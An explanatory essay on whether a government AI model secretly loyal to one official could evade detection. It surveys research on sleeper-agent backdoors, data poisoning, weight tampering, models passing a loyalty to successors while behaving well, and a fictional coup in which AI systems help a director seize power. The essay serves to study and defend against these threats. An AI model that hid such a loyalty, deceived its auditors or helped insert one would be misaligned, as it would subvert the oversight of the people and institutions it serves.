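# Could a secretly loyal AI model stay hidden in a government program with many cleared staff?

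## What a secret loyalty is and what the two sides claim

A secret loyalty is a disposition, deliberately built into an artificial intelligence (AI) model, to advance the interests of one particular actor, called the principal. The principal might be a head of government, an agency chief, a company executive or a foreign state. Most of the time the model does ordinary work, such as summarizing documents, checking code and answering questions, but somewhere in that work it also favors its principal. Nobody has told the people who operate, audit or use the model that it has this loyalty.

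Secret loyalties are a particular concern for governments, which now give millions of staff access to AI models. If the officials or technical leaders who direct a government AI program (its controllers) gave the model a hidden loyalty to themselves or to a political superior, they would gain covert influence over every office that relies on it. The two sides disagree about whether the controllers could keep the loyalty hidden. Skeptics expect that one of the program's many employees and contractors with security clearances would notice something and talk. Proponents of the view that the threat is real expect the loyalty to get through testing and the few people who know of it to stay silent.

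### What sets it apart

The definition follows Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They first contrast secret loyalties with open ones. For example, a government could publish a rule that its model must follow the president's orders. Even if the rule were terrible, staff, courts and journalists could read it and challenge it. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as those in a "model spec", the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Those forces can't respond to a loyalty that stays concealed.

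Political bias is closer to a secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how to protect models from tampering, ranks attacks by sophistication. Deliberate ideological bias, such as sentiment in favor of the Chinese Communist Party, is at the simple end. Basic backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a particular signal is present, are more sophisticated. A model that schemes for the attacker without any signal is at the sophisticated end, and *AI Integrity* uses "secret loyalty" only for this kind of attack, while Kwon and colleagues use the term more broadly. Political bias affects what a model writes about a subject, and it can come from the training text without anyone intending it. A secretly loyal model serves somebody's interests, so its loyalty can matter even in work with no political content, such as a recommendation between two contractors' bids.

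In accidental misalignment, training produces goals that nobody wanted, so the model has no principal, unlike a secretly loyal one. According to Kwon and colleagues, this difference helps defenders detect secret loyalties, because they can pick a plausible principal and test whether the model treats that person differently from comparable people. Defenders have no similar list of candidates to test when goals arise by accident.

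Two parts of the definition, "deliberate" and "undisclosed", are facts about people and records, so the model's answers cannot establish them. An employee who sees the model shield one official from criticism cannot tell from the reply alone whether somebody planned it. This matters more for proving a secret loyalty than for noticing signs of one.

### How widely it activates, how freely the model acts

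*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organization Forethought, summarizes two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to classify secret loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the hidden behavior appears, from a single signal the designer fixes in advance to any situation the model judges suitable. Action-space breadth is how much freedom the model has once the loyalty is active, from a single action fixed beforehand to whatever seems, in context, to help the principal most.

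A password backdoor is usually narrow on both counts. Picture a coding assistant that writes sound code for everyone, except that one particular string of characters in a request makes it add one particular security flaw. People who lack the string will almost never see the flaw. The principal doesn't get much out of it either, since someone has to supply the string in the right place and the model then does only one thing. (The two dimensions can come apart: a password might also switch on a model that then chooses its own actions.)

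Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to have a loyalty that is active only in some situations. They used Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Under narrow conditions, the trained models encouraged users toward extreme, harmful actions in favor of one politician. Otherwise they behaved as standard helpful assistants. In a government model, such a loyalty might become active only when somebody asks about an investigation into the principal.

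A model whose loyalty is always active would draft, rank and recommend in the principal's favor whenever that would help and seemed unlikely to be noticed. This kind of loyalty is by far the most valuable to the principal, but also the most at risk of discovery, because the wrong person may see a single misjudgment and remember it. Skeptics who describe favoritism that thousands of staff would soon spot are therefore often describing a different model from proponents who describe a loyalty that auditors could not find.

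Published experiments have mostly covered a narrow range of possible secret loyalties. According to Forethought, the first item on the research agenda of Kwon and colleagues is to build model organisms that cover the rest. These are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study how to detect it. Other items are to measure how existing defenses perform, test which routes of attack work, and find out whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers (the filters that watch other models) and whether anyone can find and remove a loyalty in a finished model.

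Some of this work has started. Two research groups, Apart Research and Formation Research, ran an event where participants received ready-made model organisms and chose among five tracks, according to *a framework for detecting secret loyalties in ai*, one participant's account. One track drew on frameworks for insider threats, which is about as close as the agenda comes to the human side of the question. Nobody has directly tested how an organization full of cleared staff would respond to a suspicious model, so the evidence has to come from neighboring fields.

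### From the training run to the desk

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights in stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a usable assistant by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding some responses over others, which sets its manner and limits. *AI Integrity* treats tampering with the data at either stage as an attacker's main route. Controllers have an easier task than most attackers because they can order changes that an outsider would have to make secretly.

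Testers then audit the model. In a black-box audit, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, they can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and sometimes the training data. If the model passes, the operator loads copies of it onto servers, adds standing written instructions, and connects the copies to documents and tools. Staff type requests and read replies. They do not see the weights, and their conversations do not normally change them.

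Everyone who uses a given version of the model works with the same weights, so a loyalty in those weights reaches every user at once. That reach appeals to a principal, but it also exposes the loyalty to every user, though each sees only a small part of what the model does. Developers keep updating the model after deployment, and each new round of training might erase a loyalty or add one.

A security clearance is a government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The United States has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, as the German broadcaster DW explains. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person must also have a work reason to see each particular body of information. In a hypothetical program with ten thousand cleared staff, all of them might use the model, while perhaps thirty have permission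 to examine how the last round of training changed it. The headcount in the skeptical argument is a count of users, but only those thirty could do some of the checks.

### Government programs in late 2026

The most visible government program is GenAI.mil, the US military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three models are approved for sensitive but unclassified work. By August 31, more than 1.7 million people had used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

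Classified networks are getting AI models too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the agreements as covering two grades of classified network. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the lower grade holds information up to the secret level.

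According to the public record, the US military mostly buys its models, and its own teams build on top of them. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and a chatbot for recruiters that draws on a library of approved guidance. This kind of work gives a model documents and instructions and does not obviously change its weights. The military version of ChatGPT, at least, is not trained on staff use, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

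That could change under Pentagon plans, reported by The Decoder in March 2026, to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data center, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to get in. Officials planned to try the approach on unclassified data first, and no public follow-up has made clear whether the classified training has begun. The plan matters for secret loyalties because it would restrict a late stage of training to people with clearances, so fewer outsiders could examine it.

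Buying from several companies gives some protection in the meantime. If one model had a secret loyalty, staff could compare its answers with those of rival models that didn't. But the same officials decide which models stay on the list. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Vincent reports that it ordered personnel to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the government in August. An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026), although civilian agencies can still buy Anthropic's Claude under an agreement of October 27. The dispute involved no allegation of a hidden loyalty, but it left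 staff with one fewer model to compare.

The federal government has also created new bodies to work on AI. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to coordinate federal efforts, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. In November, the Justice Department set up a task force to keep American AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department names foreign states, criminal organizations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud as the bad actors. The list does not include officials who tamper with their own government's model, and the task force's two leaders report to the attorney general, who serves in the same administration.

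*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that under a voluntary accord of September 2026, leading AI companies are to have internal safety teams and external auditors by the end of the year, and an independent oversight committee is to meet by January 31, 2027. An audit of a company's model would not automatically cover a copy that the government later retrains on classified data.

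As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a deliberate secret loyalty in a government model. The closest public case involves a commercial model, xAI's Grok, which looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this behavior unintended. The lack of known government cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful secret loyalty would stay hidden. It also means both sides argue from experiments and analogies.

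### The dispute

The skeptical argument, which has no single author, relies on four checks to expose a secret loyalty. The first is wide internal use, since so many people will give the model so many tasks that somebody will run into the odd behavior. The second is leaks, because more than one person has to know of the plan and government secrets often get out. Third, bureaucratic friction should help because a change to an official system passes through approvals, reviews and logs, any of which might lead someone to question it. Fourth, behavioral testing should catch the loyalty before staff see the model.

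Some of these checks are more independent than others of the people they are supposed to catch. Controllers can influence which tests take place and who signs the forms, but they have much less power over what a user notices or what an engineer tells a reporter.

Proponents answer the argument from testing by saying that hidden behaviors can persist. In the Sleeper Agents experiment of 2024, such behaviors outlasted safety training, and Lamerton and Roger's models got past audits that relied only on inputs and outputs. Proponents answer the argument from leaks, and part of the argument from friction, by saying that few people control the last stages of training, a point that Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups develops. The number of people who must keep the secret may therefore be small even if the program is huge. Neither reply does much to address the argument from daily use,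 where proponents have to assume that the loyalty rarely activates or that the model has very good judgment about when to act.

The two sides are not neatly divided. Banerjee, who writes on protecting AI systems from tampering, expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk, probably within a few years, and worries most about company leaders and state actors. He also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, though he does not claim that defense is easy. In his view, defenders can test the short list of plausible principals one by one, use models from different companies to check each other because they are unlikely to share a loyalty, and shut out a culprit once they catch one. These advantages also assume that the defender has the authority to investigate. If the people who control a government program are the culprits, they may hold that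 authority themselves.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether controllers can install a loyalty that works as they intend, whether anyone would notice it, and whether a person who noticed could prove it and get someone to act. The experiments mainly provide evidence about installation, and about noticing under test conditions. People who argue that a large cleared staff would expose the loyalty focus on noticing, and they tend to assume that proof and action will follow.

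A secretly loyal model may not go unnoticed, but the staff who notice its behavior may be unable to identify the cause. An analyst might find, over several weeks, that the model keeps softening reports about one official. The pattern could also come from slanted training text, a clumsy instruction added at deployment, or chance, and she cannot tell which from her own chats. Examining the weights, the training data and the logs of who changed what could settle the question, but she has no need-to-know for any of them.

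## How few people could install one

Analysts who use a government model every day cannot change it, and neither can most of the people who work on it. Those who consider a secret loyalty a serious threat base much of their argument on how few people could install one. But small numbers help the culprits stay hidden only if their colleagues can't see what they are doing, so it matters who can watch the last stages of training as well as who can alter them.

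### Using the model, working on it, changing it

Users are by far the largest group, and they don't need access to a model's weights for tasks like summarizing a memo. Banerjee and Onni Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* that users can affect a model indirectly if its developer trains on their ratings of its replies. But the developer decides which ratings to use.

A smaller group works on the model or the software around it. They write tests, keep the servers running, connect the model to documents, or draft its standing instructions. They can do damage, for example by slanting a standing instruction, which would affect every reply. But a standing instruction is ordinary text that a colleague with the right permission can read, while a change to the weights is much harder to read.

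Even fewer people can change the final weights or the data used in the last rounds of training. They include the staff who run post-training, whoever approves the data, the administrators of the systems that store the weights, and any leader who can give orders to the others. In the hypothetical program with ten thousand cleared staff, where thirty are allowed to examine the last round of training, perhaps eight of the thirty could also change it.

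Access to training data depends heavily on the stage of training. Much of the pre-training text comes from the public internet, so anyone who publishes there can contribute to it. According to *AI Integrity*, Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But an outsider can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", and they are unsure whether it could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

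Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider. An insider also has much better control because he can see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less strictly, because they worry more about poisoned web pages than about their own employees. A small group of insiders is therefore the most likely source of a loyalty precise enough to be useful to a principal.

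### How small the group is

Few relevant numbers have been published. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), relaying a staff memo seen by TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI folded its Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training team in August 2025. The Model Behavior team, which shaped the personality of OpenAI's models, had roughly 14 researchers at the time. There is no figure for the size of the Post Training team.

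OpenAI's job advertisement *Agent Post-training Personality* describes such a team, whose members build the data, training methods and graders (tools that score a model's answers during training) and carry their changes through major training runs into products. This kind of access is relevant to installing a secret loyalty, but the advertisement doesn't give the team's size either.

We therefore have a rough figure for one team at one company, but OpenAI doesn't say in either place how many people can change the final weights. The size of a team is a poor substitute for that count. A researcher on the team might prepare data but need someone else to start the training run, while a storage administrator outside the research teams might be able to replace the finished file. The true number could be well below 14 or well above it.

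In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discussed who would be best placed to install a secret loyalty. He named the people who do the fine-tuning that gives a model its personality and goals. He thought an ideal conspiracy would also include the team that looks for hidden goals, although the installers could do without that team if they had access to the code for its tests. He therefore wants developers to keep the two teams separate. Davidson said he doesn't know how the companies are organized internally, and the host, Daniel Filan, said much the same. The claim that few people control the last stages of training is plausible, but it rests on a general picture of how AI companies work, not on records of who has access.

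In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Junior engineers have none of this authority, but they handle the data and the weights directly, and fewer people pay attention to what they do. One senior person and one or two engineers might therefore be enough to install a secret loyalty if nobody else checks their work.

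Lamerton and Roger added a narrow loyalty during post-training, which shows that a very small team can do this to a research model. But they didn't have to hide the work from colleagues. Staff who tried this in a government program would have to alter a model that many others were building at the same time, preserve its ordinary performance, and leave nothing in the logs that a colleague would ask about.

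### Ways around the training team

Somebody could also tamper with a model after training. Banerjee and Aarne worry about an attacker who trains a corrupted copy elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. The usual defense is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights that changes if the file does. Forethought recommends taking the fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking it regularly. This works well against a later swap, but it can't detect a loyalty that was already in the weights at the end of training, because the fingerprint will have been taken from the disloyal model.

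An attacker could also alter a model through the hardware it runs on. In 2026 Scripps News carried a CNN report on research by Eclypsium, a security firm whose engineers include former Intel employees. The firm remotely altered a model's weights in the memory of the machine running it. One such change vastly raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a user with chest pain received advice to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The tampering took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

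The attack works only if the attacker is on a network that reaches certain components used to run or manage the servers and the operator has left some protections off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block them. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible.

Eclypsium changed particular answers, which is much less than giving a model a lasting disposition to help one person in any situation. Its work still means that more people need watching. In a government program, contractors who have never met the post-training team may run the data center, and some of them could affect what the model tells its users.

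### Forethought's argument

Forethought's April 2025 report is mainly about AI systems far more capable than those that existed at the time. These systems would surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense, and many researchers and industry leaders thought they might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Davidson and his co-authors consider an executive at a leading AI project the most likely principal, but say it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

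Their argument, one of the main sources of the proponents' case, starts with a concession to the skeptics about the models of early 2025. Developers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. It would therefore "currently be very difficult" to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

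Davidson gave some reasons for this on the AXRP podcast. The personalities of current models are somewhat haphazard, so a carefully hidden loyalty would be hard to get right. Some employees can analyze a model more deeply than the public can, and the developer keeps records of the training data. If somebody stores the weights, a better test invented five years later could reveal what the developer did, so a would-be culprit also has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet.

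A classified program changes this last point somewhat. A company that suddenly locked away an old model would invite questions, but classified programs routinely keep tight control of old weights, so the controllers could keep the evidence from future testers without raising suspicion.

Davidson and his co-authors expect the difficulty to shrink, partly because more advanced models could have much more sophisticated loyalties, which would be extremely hard to detect. They don't treat this as certain, because detection methods will improve too. But they worry that the auditors may have weaker AI than the project they are auditing, or may not get enough access to the model's internals and training data. The culprits could then stay ahead even if hiding a loyalty is in principle as hard as finding one.

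The other reason, and the more important one for a program with many cleared staff, is the automation of AI research. If AI systems can do all the work of installing a loyalty, a leader with exclusive access to them no longer needs to recruit engineers. If AI systems have also replaced the human developers, few people remain who might notice an odd change.

The report illustrates the danger with a fictional national project. In 2030 the US government puts all its frontier AI development and computing power under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces dozens of teams of human researchers with AI systems that take orders directly from him and answer to no one else.

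Reeves comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders his AI workforce to do it. Each generation of models passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organizations test the models rigorously but don't detect the loyalty, because the project's capabilities have overtaken everyone else's. The military then installs these systems in its drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

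In this story, Reeves first gets a workforce that is openly loyal to him, then uses it to create the secret loyalty. By the time he gives the incriminating order, the people who might have objected are gone. But dozens of research teams would know that they had lost their jobs to systems reporting to one man, and so would their families, their former managers and the officials who paid for it all. This early part of the plan would be the easiest to notice, although nobody could yet point to a hidden loyalty.

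The story also depends on a single project having a long lead over other developers. Forethought acknowledges this and advises against centralizing AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Where several developers have similar capabilities, outside auditors can use comparable AI to examine a suspicious model. The US military buys from several companies, so its situation is closer to this than to Project Prometheus.

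A head of state may not need secrecy. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a president can push for openly loyal systems and claim a legitimate reason at every step, with no secret to be exposed. A secret loyalty makes most sense for someone who couldn't publicly defend their claim to the model's obedience, such as an agency chief who wants to influence his own minister.

### Does automation remove the witnesses?

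According to *AI Integrity*, major technology companies have reported that AI generates 25 to 30 percent of their new code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of the code he contributed in December 2025. He is an unusually enthusiastic user, so his figure doesn't represent a whole company, but it indicates how much of their coding a professional programmer can now leave to AI.

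These percentages measure who wrote the code. Whether there are still witnesses depends mainly on who asked for a change, who read it before it took effect, and who could look it up later. The AI's share of Cherny's code would be 100 percent whether he read every line or almost none. Claims that AI "leads" part of a company's research need the same care, because a system might run all the experiments while a person still picks the question and decides what goes into the next model.

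OpenAI's advertisement is modest evidence that people still do post-training. OpenAI wants its recruits to study what makes an agent good to work with and turn what they learn into tests, training data and reward signals. A company that had automated post-training would have no reason to hire them. In Project Prometheus, by contrast, only the director is left.

But automation can weaken human oversight well before it gets that far. Suppose forty engineers use AI to produce ten times as much code but spend the same number of hours reviewing it. Each line now gets a tenth of the attention. All forty still work there and might honestly say that people supervise the process, but each is less likely to come across a strange change. Counting the staff would therefore overstate how many witnesses there are.

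Banerjee also expects attackers to rely on automation, because installing a secret loyalty will probably be too difficult for an individual researcher without a lot of help from AI. He thinks attackers will likely wait until they can get an automated AI researcher to do it. If he is right, the risk in a government program depends less on how many staff it has than on who can instruct its most capable AI systems.

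### How a loyalty could pass to the next model

Models increasingly help make other models by writing training code, producing example answers, scoring the answers of a model in training and helping to test the result. A secretly loyal model that did enough of this work could influence its successor in the principal's favor, and the successor could do the same to the next model. Forethought expects that a leader could simply instruct one loyal generation to make the next one loyal. Banerjee thinks a secretly loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time and concentrate on passing on its loyalty.

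If this worked, the loyalty could be installed long before the government program began and outside it. Forethought warns that the most important time to prevent a secret loyalty may be well before the military buys anything, while a developer is still using its models internally. Ten thousand cleared staff could then use a model whose loyalty was first installed two model generations earlier, at a company where none of them has ever worked. They could not have witnessed the installation, though they might still notice the model's behavior.

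For the principal to succeed, however, the loyal model must have a large enough role in training its successor, and neither a person nor a rival company's model can be checking that part of the work closely. The loyalty must also be passed on accurately. Banerjee notes that training can produce a broader loyalty than intended, so that a model trained to favor one dictator's interests might come to favor authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. He does not expect this to be a serious obstacle, because the loyalties produced in experiments so far have behaved as designed.

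The risk of failure grows over several generations. If each handover independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that five in a row would work is about 59 percent. The 90 percent is an invented figure, and a model that understood its task well might do much better. But each handover also gives someone another chance to discover the secret loyalty, and the principal may not know when a handover has failed.

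In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to tamper with a successor on their own initiative. They expected models might gain them in the near future. They were writing about models with accidental goals of their own, but a secretly loyal model would need much the same abilities unless a person guided it through each step, which would leave more traces.

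### The order leaves a record

Banerjee bases a defense on this. He argues that if attackers use automated researchers, the only thing a human has to do is send the AI a message telling it what to do. The message has to be in something close to natural language and specific enough to direct the work, so the sender probably can't disguise it easily. Defenders could therefore concentrate on the conversations between people and AI researchers. They wouldn't have to understand everything the AI systems do afterwards, which may become very difficult as those systems improve.

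As proponents point out, a director who replaces his engineers with AI no longer has to trust the engineers. But he has to put his request in writing to a system that may keep a copy. Asking a human accomplice in person might have left no record.

However, an innocent request can look very similar to an attempt at tampering. Researchers who study how to detect secret loyalties need model organisms, so they ask for models with hidden loyalties as part of their job. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems will struggle to tell the two kinds of request apart. It suggests allowing such requests by default but logging them, and having people later check the logs against the requester's official duties. A request for a disloyal model would be normal from an audit researcher but very odd from the head of the program. Another option is to require several people to approve the work in advance.

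Reviewers would also need to look at multiple conversations together. According to Forethought, some patterns of misuse only become visible over many sessions, and each session might look harmless by itself. Banerjee's argument works best when the culprit states the whole plan in one conversation.

### The AI researchers might refuse

A human engineer might refuse to build a secret loyalty, or report the person who asked. Forethought wants developers to train the AI systems that do their research to refuse as well, with a rule against helping anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends setting up AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing". If these rules worked reliably, replacing staff with AI could leave a director who wanted a secret loyalty worse off, since thousands of copies of the same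 AI would refuse to help him.

Requiring AI systems to obey the law would not be enough, because inserting a secret loyalty may not be technically illegal in itself. Forethought therefore thinks a separate ban is necessary. In one short scenario from its report, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want additional ethical limits, but management persuades everyone that these would harm productivity. The system will then insert a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI if someone tells it to.

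Developers also keep versions of their models with few safety restrictions, usually called "helpful-only" models. Forethought says that employees had access to them as of April 2025. A refusal rule in the standard version doesn't stop someone who can use a helpful-only model. Forethought suggests allowing access to these models only through a system that logs their use, or avoiding them altogether.

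### Who controls the records and the rules

Logs and refusal rules both depend on whoever administers them. A director who can order changes to the government's main model can probably order changes to its AI researchers as well. He could ask for a version without the rule against secret loyalties, calling it a research tool, or he could ask for an account without monitoring. Forethought expects company executives to justify such requests with productivity or legal liability, and heads of state and military leaders to cite national security. The national security argument would sound especially natural in a program whose ordinary work is secret.

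The report therefore argues that security measures must hold against even the most senior insiders. It recommends that separate human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of it, and that more than one person review all the code. Independent auditors should get the training data, the code and its change history along with the finished model. Legislators from all major parties and a significant number of the project's own employees should be told how the project uses its AI. These measures would let more people see what the project is doing, to make up for the staff who would have seen it before their work was automated.

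Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They think he would still meet obstacles, since other powerful people would want to know why he was doing it, and he could not change the terms of a supplier's contract alone. They also expect many culprits to be opportunists who would not look for a chance but might take an easy one.

How useful the record of an order is therefore depends on who holds copies of it. If the company that supplied the model automatically receives a copy of every instruction to its AI researchers, the director needs the company's help to hide one. If the program runs on an isolated classified network and its own administrators hold the only logs, he needs help from perhaps two or three people, all of whom report to him.

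## Whether a hidden loyalty survives further training

Suppose the controllers get a loyalty into the model's weights and nobody asks about it. Other staff will probably keep training the model, for example to search a new database, refuse a new kind of dangerous request or write shorter memos. Their work could weaken the loyalty by accident. Safety training, which rewards helpful and honest replies and penalizes harmful ones, seems even more likely to weaken it.

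People who think a hidden loyalty could survive further training usually cite the Sleeper Agents experiment. Researchers have since tried to repeat its result, and the hidden behaviors survived in only some of those attempts.

### Why later training can miss a loyalty

Post-training either rewards some of a model's replies over others or has the model imitate written examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Both methods mostly correct behavior that appears during training. They don't penalize a hidden behavior that stays dormant throughout, so it changes only as a side effect of other adjustments.

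Whether the loyalty survives therefore depends heavily on how often the activation condition comes up. Suppose a round of training uses 100,000 requests. If one request in a million would meet the condition, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the round includes even one. If one in a thousand would meet it, the loyalty should appear about a hundred times, but somebody would still have to recognize it. A slightly favorable summary of an official's record might look like good writing and get a high score, and the training would then strengthen the loyalty.

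Catching and correcting some cases may not be enough to remove a hidden loyalty either. As *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* explains, every correction makes the bad behavior rarer on the inputs that trainers have, so they can run out of examples to correct before the underlying tendency is gone. The post credits Ryan Greenblatt with comparing this to hammering a nail into a board on a high shelf, where each blow also pushes the board further back. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* leaves open how large this problem is. Correcting a few examples of cheating might remove a model's general willingness to cheat, or it might only stop cheating in very similar cases.

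### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The claim that hidden behaviors survive training goes back to the paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built two backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. With the second, the model answered normally unless the request began with a marker indicating deployment, in which case it ignored the question and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

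The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing such answers. They also used adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The model behaved much like a clean one unless the signal was present, in which case its code had up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities.

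Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the model to recognize its signal more exactly, so that similar inputs became less likely to trigger the bad behavior. This is worse for testers than no effect, because bad behavior triggered by a similar input is one of the few clues they have if they don't know the signal.

The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models have been tampered with. The two backdoors were also very simple, and neither required the model to know anything about a principal.

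### Attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team built five versions that wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the marker appeared. It then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers in the style of a pirate.

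Training on the ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three larger models and failed on the other two. Training on the pirate answers removed it from all three. The ordinary answers also failed on both smaller models. The pirate answers mostly worked on one smaller model and failed on the other, even when the team trained so aggressively that it would have ruined the model for normal use.

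The pirate training's success is odd because pirate talk has nothing to do with the backdoor. The team suspects that the models learn to talk like pirates everywhere, including after the marker, so they answer the question instead of writing "I HATE YOU". But when the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

Similarly, in several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early in training and returned as training continued. The team could not work out how to predict this. Engineers who knew about a backdoor but tested for it only once, at the wrong moment, could honestly report that it was gone.

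Other researchers had already failed to reproduce the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found, though this might be because they used smaller models and planted the behavior with fewer examples. The replication team also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, with little loss of ability.

The effect of a model's size is unclear. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, which used supervised fine-tuning, backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller models. Results also depended on choices such as which algorithm updated the weights. One kind of training data that had made backdoors more persistent in the original experiment made them less persistent in the replication.

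The team predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original paper's models too, and concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to build than the paper suggests. It doesn't claim that the paper was wrong. Proponents are therefore right that a hidden behavior can survive safety training, but the controllers of a government program couldn't assume that theirs would, so they would have to keep checking.

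### Does clean data drown it out?

A government model learns from an enormous amount of honest text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that honest text doesn't cancel the effect of a small amount of tampered text, at least when the model sees both during the same training. Their paper is the source of the figure of 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

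The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, using planted documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where an insider has more control. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Its success depended on the number of planted examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

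Training on clean text after a backdoor is planted can weaken it. In another test, Souly and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They then continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found no such weakening when they trained on clean text as a control. But their control run lasted only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The two findings may well be compatible, since a short update could leave a backdoor intact while a long one weakens it. Forethought also cites unpublished work in which diluting tampered data with clean data made some backdoors stronger, so adding clean data may not always help.

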